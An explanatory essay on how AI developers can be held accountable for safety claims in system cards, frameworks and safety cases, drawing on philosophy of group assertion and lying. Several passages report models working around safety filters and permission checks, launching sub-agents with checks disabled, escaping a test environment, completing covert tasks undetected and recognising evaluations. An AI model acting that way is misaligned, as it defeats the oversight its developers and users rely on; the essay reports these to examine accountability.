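# How AI Companies Can Be Held Accountable for the Safety Claims They Publish

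## What do AI developers claim about safety, and what would it mean to answer for it?

AI developers, the firms that train and release AI models, publish safety claims alongside those models. They may claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, that it has the ability but protections are in place, or that they will act in a stated way if the danger grows. These claims matter most when they come from frontier developers, the few firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that make the most capable models, because outsiders can rarely run the same tests under the same conditions. A hospital, a minister or a newspaper reader who wants to know whether a new model could help someone build a weapon usually has to start from what its developer has published.

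A developer is accountable for a published safety claim if someone can make the developer explain it, judge the explanation, and impose a consequence if the claim was wrong. Much of the theory of accountability was developed for ministers and public agencies, so applying it to an AI company takes some care. The first step is to look at the documents that developers publish.

### The documents

A developer publishes a system card with a new model. In the card for its GPT-5.6 models of July 2026, OpenAI described the document as a "detailed report of the work we did to understand and mitigate" safety risks before release. Much of a card consists of evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers biological weapons, hacking, honesty and the handling of harmful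 requests, among many other subjects. (Fable and Mythos are the same model. Fable is generally available with extra safeguards, some of which are relaxed for the vetted users who get Mythos.) Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and had outside testers run others.

A safety framework is a policy, published in advance, that sets out which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, compared the frameworks of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, meaning defined levels of dangerous ability at which stronger protections are required, and eight gave conditions for halting development. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives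 meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written for legal compliance, notes that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, so anyone holding the company to a claim needs to know which document it comes from.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. The method comes from older industries. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of them use it in the United Kingdom and sets out how AI developers might do the same.

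In an invented example, a developer wants to supply a telephone assistant to a chain of pharmacies. It claims that callers will hear a wrong dose in fewer than one in a thousand calls about medicines. Its argument is that the assistant is instructed to pass every question about doses to a pharmacist and a separate filter blocks any reply that mentions a dose, so a wrong dose gets through only when both safeguards fail on the same call. Its evidence is a trial of 10,000 staged calls, in which both safeguards failed together on two calls. A critic could challenge the evidence, the argument or the claim. The trial may have included no callers with strong accents. The argument may overlook a caller who reads out a dose from a website and asks whether it is right, because the filter would not block a reply of "yes". The claim may be too narrow, because the assistant could also do harm by telling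 someone with chest pain to wait until Monday.

For advanced AI, Clymer and colleagues propose a longer process. The developer describes the whole system, including its monitoring software and human staff, and the setting where it will run. The developer then lists the outcomes it must rule out and justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as that nobody can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Finally, it splits the system into smaller parts, estimates the risk from each part alone, and looks for harm the parts could cause by interacting.

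Clymer and colleagues also sort the possible arguments into four families. An inability argument is that the model could not cause the harm in any realistic setting. A control argument is that it could not do so given the restrictions around it, like the pharmacy's filter. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. A deference argument relies on the judgment of other AI systems that have earned credibility as advisers. They expected developers to move along this list as models improved. OpenAI can no longer make an inability argument about hacking. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), the GPT-6 Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

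Risk reports apply similar reasoning to a developer's models as a group. Anthropic has published them regularly since February 2026, when it adopted version 3.0 of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of an earlier system card, explains that risk reports cover Anthropic's full range of models, while a system card covers one new model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) reads much like a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, the danger that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend, rests on eight numbered claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. OpenAI has taken a similar approach, announcing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases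 into its own process.

### Results, judgements and promises

These documents mix three kinds of statement, and evidence that would sink one kind may leave another untouched.

A result is a claim about what happened in a test or under observation. Anthropic reports in the September card that its monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and in very rare cases launching subordinate agents with the checks disabled. Such cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (a completion is one model output). If that figure were false, anyone with the logs could show it by recounting. OpenAI similarly reports that in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the earlier model Sol. But flags cover only behaviour that a monitor noticed.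 Anthropic's monitoring also found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), and that statement would still be true if sandbagging had occurred and the monitors had missed it.

A judgement can require a large inference from the results. In a simulated influence campaign, a variant of Mythos 5.1 trained to help with any request scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, saying that the test appeared saturated (too easy to measure further gains) and that its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are reasonable, but Anthropic was deciding for itself whether to discount a score on its own test.

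The card's most important judgement is that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low rather than very low". In a report on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had called the comparable risk very low but not negligible. It attributes the change to its increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Neither a disaster nor a year without one would settle whether "low" was correct, because either could happen by chance. A critic has to show that Anthropic left out evidence or that a step in its reasoning fails, or produce internal records showing that the company thought the risk was higher than it said.

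In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a threshold for AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling of the firm's pace of development attributable to AI. Mowshowitz points out that METR has since estimated the speed-up of AI research inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. He acknowledges that the estimate concerned a different internal model, though one he considers reasonably close in ability. Because the estimate runs from just below a doubling to well above it, it does not refute Anthropic's judgement, but it does make a confident version of that judgement hard to defend. Even on biological weapons, where he agrees with the firm, Mowshowitz asks what higher score would have crossed the threshold. Without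 an answer, outsiders cannot say in advance what would count against the judgement.

A promise commits the firm to future conduct. In its framework, Anthropic commits to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and to publish the findings. It would break that promise by skipping the evaluations or withholding the findings, but it already redacts parts of its risk reports, so how much it may withhold is debatable. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches High until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized".

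OpenAI's promise allows it to release a model above a threshold if it judges the safeguards sufficient. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 after determining that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and said that it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards were there to "sufficiently minimize the associated risks", which is the condition it had set itself. To show that OpenAI had broken the promise, a critic would have to show that the safeguards fell short at the time of release, or that OpenAI's own reviewers thought they did. This condition, or something like it, does sometimes prevent a release. OpenAI withheld the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was not good enough at staying within its authorised scope, according to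 Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Companies can also change their promises, and all twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for their own revision.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), written by a large group of researchers from companies, universities and institutes, was an early account of how developers might make statements that others could check. It defined verifiable claims as falsifiable statements that evidence and arguments can show to be more or less likely. It observed that people who board an aircraft trust its manufacturer because of the surrounding technologies, norms, laws and institutions, not because of the manufacturer's publicity about safety. Its ten recommendations included a task force on third-party auditing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or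 to misuse it), rewards for outsiders who find flaws, the sharing of information about incidents, and precise measurement of the computing power used in a project.

Some of this is now ordinary practice, though nothing shows that the 2020 proposals caused it. Anthropic's September card covers outside red teaming and describes an incident in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment to read files outside it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on evaluations by two outside testers, the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. The hardware proposals are less evident in current practice. Anthropic's card, for example, has no section on secure chips or on measuring computing power. Brundage and colleagues also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified at all, and that verification would need to be combined with oversight bodies.

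### What accountability requires

The most useful definition of accountability comes from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration. On his definition, one party (the actor) must explain its conduct to another (the forum) and defend it. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the judgement may have consequences for the actor. Bovens was writing about European public bodies, but he allows the actor to be an organisation and the forum to be anything from a court to a journalist.

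Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if no one imposes it. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions" because it covers resignation, bad publicity and even reward, and because the forum that exposes a failure need not be the one that punishes it.

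By this standard, publishing a system card is not yet accountability. Bovens excludes information that an organisation gives to the public at large, and he treats transparency only as a precondition because it does not guarantee that any particular forum will scrutinise the information. The actor must also feel obliged to give an account, and cannot be free to offer whatever account it likes. A law can create that obligation. California's Senate Bill 53, for example, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Bovens also counts obligations that an organisation takes on itself, such as voluntary audits, so a developer that volunteers its evidence can qualify if somebody is able to question it and attach consequences to its answer.

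Answerability, liability and blame are different, though ordinary speech often confuses them. Suppose a reporter discovers that the 10,000 staged calls used to test the pharmacy assistant were all in English, while a third of the pharmacies' customers speak another language. Answerability is the firm's duty to respond by explaining why the trial was so limited, producing the records and correcting the published figure. Liability is the legal duty to pay, stop or repair, and it arises if, say, a customer took a wrong dose and a court finds the firm responsible. Blame is the moral judgment that somebody did wrong, and it depends on what people knew and could have done. The firm might still owe compensation after answering fully. If its managers knew about the gap and published anyway, it might deserve blame even without being legally liable. A developer that promptly corrects an honest mistake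 has answered for it, and there may be nobody to blame.

### Who can ask

A developer may face at least six forums, which differ most in what they can do after hearing its answer. Regulators can demand information and penalise breaches, within the powers a statute gives them. Courts can order payment or a change of conduct, but only if somebody brings a case. Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because judges work from detailed standards. Business customers can ask for evidence before they sign, and go elsewhere if it doesn't satisfy them. Investors have a growing stake in whether safety claims are true. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was days away from its stock-market debut and that OpenAI had postponed its own listing until 2027.

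Researchers can often ask the best questions but have the least power to compel an answer. METR or Apollo Research can publish a finding that embarrasses a developer, but, like the ombudsmen and audit offices Bovens describes, they leave others to act on it. The public can complain, boycott and vote. Bovens doubts whether citizens' groups are full forums, since they often have no way to pass judgement or impose a sanction. He also describes a "problem of many eyes", in which an actor answers to many forums that each want different information and apply different criteria. An investor, for example, may accept a disclosed risk that a regulator would not tolerate.

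AI developers' safety claims all raise the same two difficulties, because the claimant is an organisation. First, when Anthropic writes "We judge", it is not obvious who "we" is. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. If the resulting claim was careless, the fault could lie with any of them or in how they work together. Second, philosophers dispute whether a firm can assert or believe anything in its own right.

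The other difficulty is opacity, meaning that outsiders, or the developer itself, cannot see why a system behaves as it does. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at completing covert side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra did. A model that behaves well in a test may therefore be safe, or it may behave differently when it detects a test, and the firm that publishes the result may be unable to tell which.

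## Can a firm make a claim, believe it or lie about it?

Most people would say that Volkswagen lied about its cars' emissions. This assumes that a company can make a claim and know that the claim is false. Philosophers largely agree that a firm makes a claim when someone with the authority to commit it speaks on its behalf. Belief is harder to explain, because a firm has no brain and its staff may disagree, but it is hard to see how a firm could lie without having beliefs.

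Companies can exploit the confusion. Megan Hyska (2023) describes two cases in *On Group Lies and Lying to Oneself*. Volkswagen blamed its deception on "a couple of software engineers". National Semiconductor, which sold the US Defense Department chips it had failed to test, took full responsibility as a company and denied that any individual employee deserved blame. An AI developer that published a false safety claim could try to do either, so it matters who made the claim and who knew what.

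### How a group makes a claim

A group can assert something jointly, as two scientists do when they write an article together, or through a spokesperson with the authority to speak for it. Companies normally make official statements through a spokesperson. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher who studies testimony, gave an influential account of both kinds of assertion in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). In joint assertion, the members coordinate their actions so that together they reasonably intend to convey a piece of information. In assertion through a spokesperson, the spokesperson reasonably intends to convey it, has the authority to convey information on that subject, and speaks by virtue of that authority. Because spokespersons can improvise, Lackey accepts that a group may assert something every one of its members would protest against, as Säde Hormio notes in *Group Lies and the Narrative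 Constraint* (2022). Lackey thinks groups should therefore choose their representatives carefully.

Neri Marsili, in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, argues that Lackey's definition is too broad, because people can convey things without asserting them. In his example, a company called Nicotella discovers that the battery of its new e-cigarette can explode. The board hides the evidence, launches the product, and tells the marketing staff to claim only that the smoke is safe, which is true, so that customers will conclude that the whole device is safe. Lackey's definition would count that conclusion as Nicotella's assertion, and therefore as a lie, although the company misled people without saying anything false. Marsili makes a similar point about a cosmetics firm whose label advises customers to use its conditioner with its own shampoo, although the firm knows that doing so has no advantage.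 The label gives advice, which is not an assertion.

Safety claims can mislead in the same way. Suppose the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant advertises that its filter blocks every reply that mentions a dose. The claim is true, but the firm knows that the assistant can still confirm a wrong dose by saying "yes". On Marsili's view, the firm has misled the pharmacies but not lied to them.

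Marsili defines a spokesperson's assertion for a group as explicitly stating a claim, presenting it as true, and committing the group to it, with the authority to do so. The group must then give reasons if someone challenges the claim, and it is open to social sanctions, such as a damaged reputation, if the claim turns out to be false. This is close to Bovens's account of accountability, which includes a duty to explain and possible consequences. If Marsili is right, a developer takes on a duty to explain a safety claim by publishing it, even where nobody has the power to enforce that duty.

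Marsili's definition fits the ordinary difference between lying and misleading better than Lackey's does. But it is too narrow to cover everything a developer should answer for, because a hospital that relies on a false implication is no better off than one that relies on an explicit false statement. Marsili allows that Lackey's broader definition may suit testimony, which can include what a speaker only implies.

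### What makes a false claim a lie

Lackey sets three conditions for a group lie. The group states something to an audience, it believes that what it states is false, and it intends to deceive the audience about it. (Her wording for the third condition is an intention "to be deceptive", which covers concealing information as well as trying to create a false belief.)

Her main example, from *Group belief*, a post for Oxford University Press, is a slightly fictionalised Philip Morris. The tobacco company's directors all believe the scientific evidence that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because so much money is at stake, they jointly agree on an official company position that smoking is neither highly addictive nor bad for people's health. The company then publishes this in all its advertising.

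Lackey uses the example against philosophers such as Margaret Gilbert, who think that a group believes whatever its members jointly and openly accept as the group's view. On Gilbert's account, the directors' agreement means that Philip Morris believes smoking is harmless, so its advertisements are sincere. Lackey considers this a decisive objection, because any board could then turn a lie into a sincere statement by voting to accept it. On her own account, a group's beliefs depend on those of its operative members, the people with authority over the matter in question. A group believes something if a significant percentage of those members believe it and their reasons, put together, do not seriously contradict one another.

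Lukas Schwengerer's *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* (2022) accepts that Philip Morris did not lie in this example, but argues that we can still blame the company for forming its belief badly. If the company had the scientific evidence, it failed to adjust its belief to fit. If only the directors had the evidence, because the company had jointly refused to accept the studies as evidence, then the company lacked evidence that any tobacco company ought to have. This account blames the company for the wrong thing. A charge of bad reasoning leaves out that the directors understood the evidence and arranged for the public to hear the opposite.

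Marsili also drops Lackey's condition that a company must intend to deceive in order to lie. He imagines a sequel to the Volkswagen scandal in which there is public proof that the directors were involved, but the company keeps denying it because a legal technicality protects them as long as the company does not admit it. Marsili counts the denial as a lie even though the company has no hope of deceiving anyone.

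A group can also lie without being sure that its statement is false. On Marsili's account, it need only be more confident that the statement is false than that it is true. A developer that states without qualification that its safeguards hold would be lying if its reviewers all thought the safeguards would probably fail, even if no reviewer was certain. If the reviewers all thought the safeguards would probably hold but had serious doubts, the statement would not be a lie, but it would still mislead by conveying more confidence than the reviewers had.

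A group can lie about its intentions by making a promise. Marsili imagines a university faculty that pledges never to accept money from a disgraced donor. The members are almost certain that the donor will never offer any, but they have decided to accept it if offered. Their pledge is a lie, even though they sincerely predict that they will never take the donor's money. By the same reasoning, a developer would be lying if it promised to stop work if it reached some threshold but planned to continue, even if it never expected to reach that threshold.

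Neither philosopher's definition covers carelessness. In an example that Marsili adapts from Lackey, a fictionalised BP announces, without having checked, that the chemicals it is spraying on an oil spill are safe. The company has no view either way, so its statement is what philosophers call bullshit, a claim made without caring whether it is true. A developer that declared a model safe without testing it would be doing the same. This could harm its customers as much as a lie would, so holding the developer accountable should not require proof that it lied, and deception law may not require such proof.

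### The uninformed spokesperson

Hyska finds a gap in Lackey's conditions. In her example, a drug company's spokesperson gets an unexpected question at a press conference about whether the company's slow-release opioid is safe if someone crushes the pill's coating. The spokesperson has the authority to answer but doesn't know what the company thinks. She guesses that it considers the pill safe, and says that it is. In fact, most of the board believes it is unsafe, because confidential tests have shown that crushing the coating defeats the slow release and raises the risk of overdose and addiction. The company has asserted something it believes is false. But nobody on the board knew she was going to say it, so on many theories of group intention the company did not intend to deceive anyone.

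That verdict may seem right when the confusion is honest. Hyska then adds an executive who deliberately kept the spokesperson uninformed so that nobody could say the company intended to deceive. The company still doesn't count as having lied, although it now seems to deserve the charge.

Lackey could reply that a group can intend something that few or none of its members are aware of. Hyska argues that this reply would force her to give up a principle she relies on elsewhere. Lackey explains why a group can assert what no member believes by pointing out that people can authorise someone else to speak for them, but not to believe for them. Nobody can authorise someone else to intend for them either, so if Lackey keeps the principle, a group's intentions have to depend on its members' intentions, and the drug company doesn't count as having lied. Giving up the principle would leave her without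 her explanation for treating assertion and belief differently.

Marsili's definition closes the gap because it doesn't require an intention to deceive. But it also seems to make the honest version of the case a lie, even though the press officer only made a bad guess. (Marsili concedes that the definition may need refining for slips of the tongue and self-deception.) In both versions, the company had the test results and sent someone who didn't have them to answer questions. It should be held accountable for that whether or not it counts as lying.

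Hyska also shows how a group could be wrong about its own beliefs. Suppose each board member has seen the test results but assumes that the others have not. Most of the board then believes that crushed pills are dangerous, but most also believes that the board thinks they are safe. An AI developer's safety staff could make the same mistake if each member privately doubted an evaluation and took the others' silence for confidence. An anonymous poll before publication might reveal the mistake.

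### A board that disbelieves its own experts

Hormio imagines a fossil fuel company whose directors sincerely believe what suits them. The company places a newspaper advertisement claiming that climate science is poorly understood and that there is no proof that fossil fuels have affected global temperatures. Its own scientists have written an internal report confirming the science, but the directors do not believe it because they regard climate change as a socialist ploy to bring in regulation. If the company believes whatever its directors believe, the advertisement is honest.

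Hormio says that it is a lie, because the operative members on whether the science is reliable are the scientists whom the company employs to assess it. The directors have authority only over what the company should do about the findings. A group can know something that only the relevant members know, so it does not matter that few people in the company have read the report. If three people handle the bookings for a choir of fifty, the choir knows its provisional autumn dates if those three do. The scientists had also sent their report to the board.

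She proposes two conditions for an organisation's statement to be honest when it claims expertise on the subject. First, the statement must not conflict with the organisation's earlier statements, or with what it and its relevant subgroups know and believe, unless it can give a coherent rationale. Second, the organisation must have formed its position in good faith, on the best available evidence. The fossil fuel company could not meet the second condition by hiring a consultancy that shared its directors' ideology.

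The word "lie" is a stretch when everyone who approved the advertisement believed it. Hormio's division of authority is still useful for AI developers. If an evaluation team finds that a model can help a novice make a weapon, the leadership can argue in public that the safeguards are good enough, or that the benefits justify the risk. It cannot honestly announce that the tests found no such ability. It is less clear who has the authority to judge whether the remaining risk is low, because both the evaluators and the leadership may claim it. If the leadership overruled the evaluators, Hormio's first condition would require it to have a coherent reason, which outsiders could ask to see.

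### Should we talk only about people?

Some philosophers think that talk of what a firm believes is shorthand for facts about individuals. On the simplest version of this view, a group believes something if all or most of its members do. Kirk Ludwig's more elaborate version, as Hormio describes it, explains collective action and spokespersons without any collective agent, and counts a group's assertion as sincere if the members are jointly committed to acting in line with it. Such views don't require a mysterious corporate mind, and they direct our questions to people, who can explain what they did and lose their jobs over it.

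The usual argument against them relies on cases in which a group seems to believe something that none of its members believes. In one case Lackey discusses, a philosophy department agrees that Jane Smith is its most qualified applicant, though each member privately thinks only that she is the applicant the administration is most likely to approve. The department recruits her and defends its choice, as it would if it believed she was the best. Lackey answers that a group can accept a view without believing it. In an interview with Richard Marshall, she compares this with a judge who takes the professional view that a defendant is innocent while personally believing he is guilty.

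Others locate a firm's beliefs in its structure or its behaviour. Richard Pettigrew (2022) describes both approaches in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*. Functionalists say that a group has a belief if some state of the group responds to evidence and guides action as a belief does in a person. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose committees process evidence and pass their conclusions to other committees until a final view appears in a report. Interpretivists say that a group has whatever beliefs best explain and predict its behaviour. A university whose pay and promotion practices undervalue women might in this sense believe that women's work is worth less, even if nobody there thinks so.

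An AI developer with an evaluation team, an advisory group and a formal release decision is much like the climate panel, so a functionalist could say that it has beliefs about its models. Whether it is also a moral agent, which can deserve blame as well as owe damages, is more controversial. The case for moral agency is that such a firm can consider objections and change its conduct, and that if many people each contributed a small error, blaming only individuals may miss most of what went wrong. The case against is that a firm cannot feel guilt, and that blaming it may shield its staff, as National Semiconductor seems to have wanted. But blaming a firm does not mean excusing its managers. Lackey wants her theory to help determine when individual members and spokespersons should also be held responsible.

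### Three reviewers and a release decision

What a firm believes can also depend on how it counts votes. Christian List and Philip Pettit have written extensively about this problem, known as the discursive dilemma. Suppose three reviewers must decide whether a developer can safely release a model. They agree that release is safe if and only if the tests drew out the model's full capability and the safeguards hold.

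| | The tests drew out the full capability | The safeguards hold | Release is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second reviewer | Yes | No | No |
| Third reviewer | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

No reviewer has made a logical mistake. If the reviewers vote on each premise and the firm draws its conclusion from the results, it concludes that release is safe, but if they vote directly on the conclusion, they find release unsafe by two to one.

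On the simplest individualist view, the firm believes that release is unsafe, because most of the reviewers do. Lackey's account gives the same answer, because two of the three operative members think release is unsafe and their reasons are compatible, since the tests may have missed something and the safeguards may also fail. A critic could dispute how well the two reviewers' views fit together, since each rejects the other's reason. On a premise-based theory, the firm believes that release is safe. On Gilbert's theory, it has no belief until the reviewers agree to let one answer stand as the firm's.

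Pettigrew favours the premise-based answer in a similar case. A hundred testers watch a batch of pencil sharpeners go through a hundred safety tests. Each tester believes that the batch passed ninety-nine of the tests, and the remaining test is different for each tester, so none of them believes that the batch is safe. But for every test, ninety-nine testers believe that the batch passed, and Pettigrew thinks it correct to say that the group believes the batch is safe. Each of his testers only lacks knowledge that the others have, whereas one release reviewer thinks that the safeguards fail and another thinks that the tests fell short. Voting on the premises overrides both objections, and if either is right, release is dangerous.

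The firm may not be lying if it publishes "safe". In a review of *The Epistemology of Groups*, Jeff Dunn imagines a group that adopts a premise-based rule because it sincerely thinks the rule will produce reliable decisions, and whose charter requires it to stick to the rule. Members of such a group cannot adjust its beliefs to suit what they want to say. A developer in that position would be reporting the result of a procedure chosen in good faith. But suppose the managers saw the three ballots, realised that a vote on the conclusion would block the release, and only then decided to count by premises. They would be acting like Lackey's tobacco directors, choosing a procedure because it let the company say what most of its reviewers thought false.

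Even from an honest developer, a system card that said only "we judge that release is safe" would mislead, because readers would assume that most of the reviewers thought so. Hormio discusses a hiring committee that must follow voting rules set from above, and says the result may be the group's decision without being what the group believes. Marsili leaves open how to combine conflicting degrees of confidence within a group. Pettigrew would prefer that people stop ascribing beliefs to groups in many contexts, because listeners often cannot tell which meaning the speaker intends. The developer could take his advice and publish the votes. Readers would not need a theory of group belief to understand that, for example, one reviewer in three thought the release safe.

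### What a company knows in law

Courts have to decide what a company knew even though these questions are unsettled. In the United States, a company is generally responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs if they act at least partly for its benefit. Courts also usually treat the company as knowing what its employees learn on the job. This approach works well if the person who published a false claim knew it was false, but less well if one engineer knows that a test was faulty, a second knows that the system card relies on a test of that kind, and the manager who approves the card knows neither.

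Under the collective knowledge doctrine, a court can treat a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved a jury instruction applying this doctrine and upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report large cash withdrawals. Lackey told Marshall that one of the main reasons for the doctrine is to discourage companies from deliberately dividing up knowledge to avoid blame.

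Later courts have been wary of applying the doctrine to false statements. In *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004), a securities fraud case, another federal appeals court looked to the state of mind of the officials who had made, approved or supplied information for the statements, rather than the combined knowledge of the whole staff. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a third appeals court rejected collective knowledge as a way to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims to the government. Innocent pieces of knowledge, even when combined, may not amount to a guilty state of mind. The two engineers and the manager have not decided to deceive anyone, and may never have spoken to one another.

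Lackey would not add up their knowledge either, but would hold the company responsible for what it should have known, given what its members knew and the norms that applied to them, including any duty to share information. Pettigrew reaches a similar conclusion. In his example, a host is about to pour a guest a drink when he reads the start of a message on his phone, warning that one of the bottles in the fridge contains white spirit. He pours the drink without opening the message to find out which bottle it is, and the guest becomes seriously ill. The host is liable although he did not know that the drink was harmful, and Pettigrew thinks the same of a company whose procedures keep it from learning about dangers to its customers. In the case of the faulty test, a court taking this approach would ask whether the first engineer had any way to warn the people writing the system card, and whether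 they would have had to listen.

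## Who answers for a document that many people and machines produced?

No one person could defend every page of a system card that covers biological weapons, hacking and honesty, because each subject needs its own specialists and few of them could check the others' work. Contractors may write test questions, outside testers run some of the evaluations, and AI models may grade the answers. An engineer who knows that a test was faulty may never meet the people who write up its result.

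Suppose the maker of the pharmacy telephone assistant based its figure, fewer than one wrong dose in a thousand calls about medicines, on 10,000 staged calls. A pharmacist wrote the scripts and an agency supplied the callers. An engineer threw out recordings with poor sound and had those calls staged again. An AI model read the transcripts and marked the wrong doses, and a product manager copied the total into the published claim. The pharmacies later find that the real rate is five in a thousand. The engineer had followed the usual rule for bad recordings, and the manager had no reason to doubt the total. But the assistant was most likely to mishear callers on bad lines, and replacing the poor recordings had removed all such calls from the trial.

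When many people and machines produce a document, it is hard to tell who should answer for it. This is usually called "the problem of many hands", a name that *A Tech Blame Game*, an article from the New England Board of Higher Education, credits to the political scientist Dennis Thompson. Too many people each hold a piece of the account, whereas in Bovens's "problem of many eyes" too many forums ask for one.

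### Four barriers to accountability

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers would make such cases common, and described four barriers to accountability: many hands, "bugs", the computer as scapegoat, and ownership without liability. Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues (2022) revised the list for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*.

Nissenbaum had found many hands at several levels of software production. Nobody in a company makes all the decisions, separate groups build separate parts, and the product depends on hardware and other companies' software. Machine learning involves more people. Some define the task and choose the data, others train and compare models, and others monitor the one in use. Many builders also start from a model that another company trained, which is itself the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still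 regard tracing a harm through this process as a solvable technical problem. In the pharmacy case, a log of the discarded recordings would explain most of the error. A firm that cannot say where a figure came from may simply have failed to keep records.

Nissenbaum used "bugs" to mean errors that programmers present as natural hazards of any large system, for which nobody is to blame. As tools improve, bugs that once seemed unavoidable can start to look negligent. But machine learning makes errors easier to excuse, because even a good statistical model makes some mistakes. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer with an expected accuracy of 94%. Its developers can dismiss any single misdiagnosis as one of the errors they predicted. If accuracy then falls well below 94%, they may call that a bug too, even when the real cause is carelessness or a change in the patients.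 A firm that chooses to publish an error rate limits its own use of this excuse. One wrong dose does not refute the pharmacy claim, but five in a thousand does.

When a computer takes over a job that a responsible person used to do, people may blame the computer for failures. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing. A model that makes plans is arguably less like a bullet than the software of 1996 was, but it still can't pay compensation or lose its job. When Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 exploited a flaw in its test environment, the people who built and approved the environment should explain why the flaw was there.

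The last barrier, ownership without liability, means owning software while denying responsibility for what it does, often through terms that customers accept with a click. An AI developer could make a confident claim in a system card and disclaim it in the terms of service.

Nissenbaum's original account tied accountability to blame, which requires that someone caused a harm and was at fault. Cooper and colleagues combine this with Bovens's definition, and ask who is accountable, for what, to whom and in what circumstances. On their account, people who did not directly cause the harm may also have to answer for it, because they can pay, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position. The pharmacies can therefore demand an explanation without first working out which employee made the mistake. The firm could have decided in advance who would give that explanation.

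### Is there an author?

Large scientific collaborations had this difficulty before AI developers did. In 2015, research groups at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a measurement of the mass of the Higgs boson with 5,154 listed authors. Some of them had died and many had not read the paper, according to the philosopher Joshua Habgood-Coote, in *What’s the Point of Authors?*

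The philosopher Quill Kukla argues in *Author TBD* (2012) that large, decentralised medical research already has, in an important sense, no author. Kukla therefore sees drug companies' use of ghostwriters to prepare medical papers as an extension of accepted practice. Most critics responding to the ghostwriting scandals had treated it as a sharp break with the norms of authorship.

Kukla later developed the argument with Bryce Huebner and Eric Winsberg, using climate science and medical trials run at many sites. According to Magnus (2018), in *Scientific Collaboration and Collaborative Knowledge*, they argue that collaborators rely on local expertise and on judgements suited to their own circumstances. Those judgements partly reflect how bad each researcher thinks one kind of error would be compared with another, and some are never written down. If someone challenges the result, there may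 be "no single justificatory story to be told". Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg doubt that even the group as a whole could answer for it. They also consider treating the group as an author in its own right, but Kasirzadeh, in *Scientific Collaboration and Collective Knowledge*, notes that this raises problems about how the group relates to its members, which their chapter does not solve.

They contrast such research with Gaspard de Prony's eighteenth-century project to calculate mathematical tables, which employed political refugees and out-of-work hairdressers who needed only to add and subtract. In their view, Prony was the author, perhaps together with the mathematicians who assisted him, because he controlled the methods and could defend the tables or correct any mistakes people found.

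A system card falls somewhere between the two. Its evaluators make many local judgements, such as when to stop looking for a way past a safeguard, and nobody could reconstruct them all. But most of the evaluators work for one company, which can require them to keep records and attend a meeting. Even if no one can explain every judgement, the company can make somebody responsible for finding the person who can explain a particular one.

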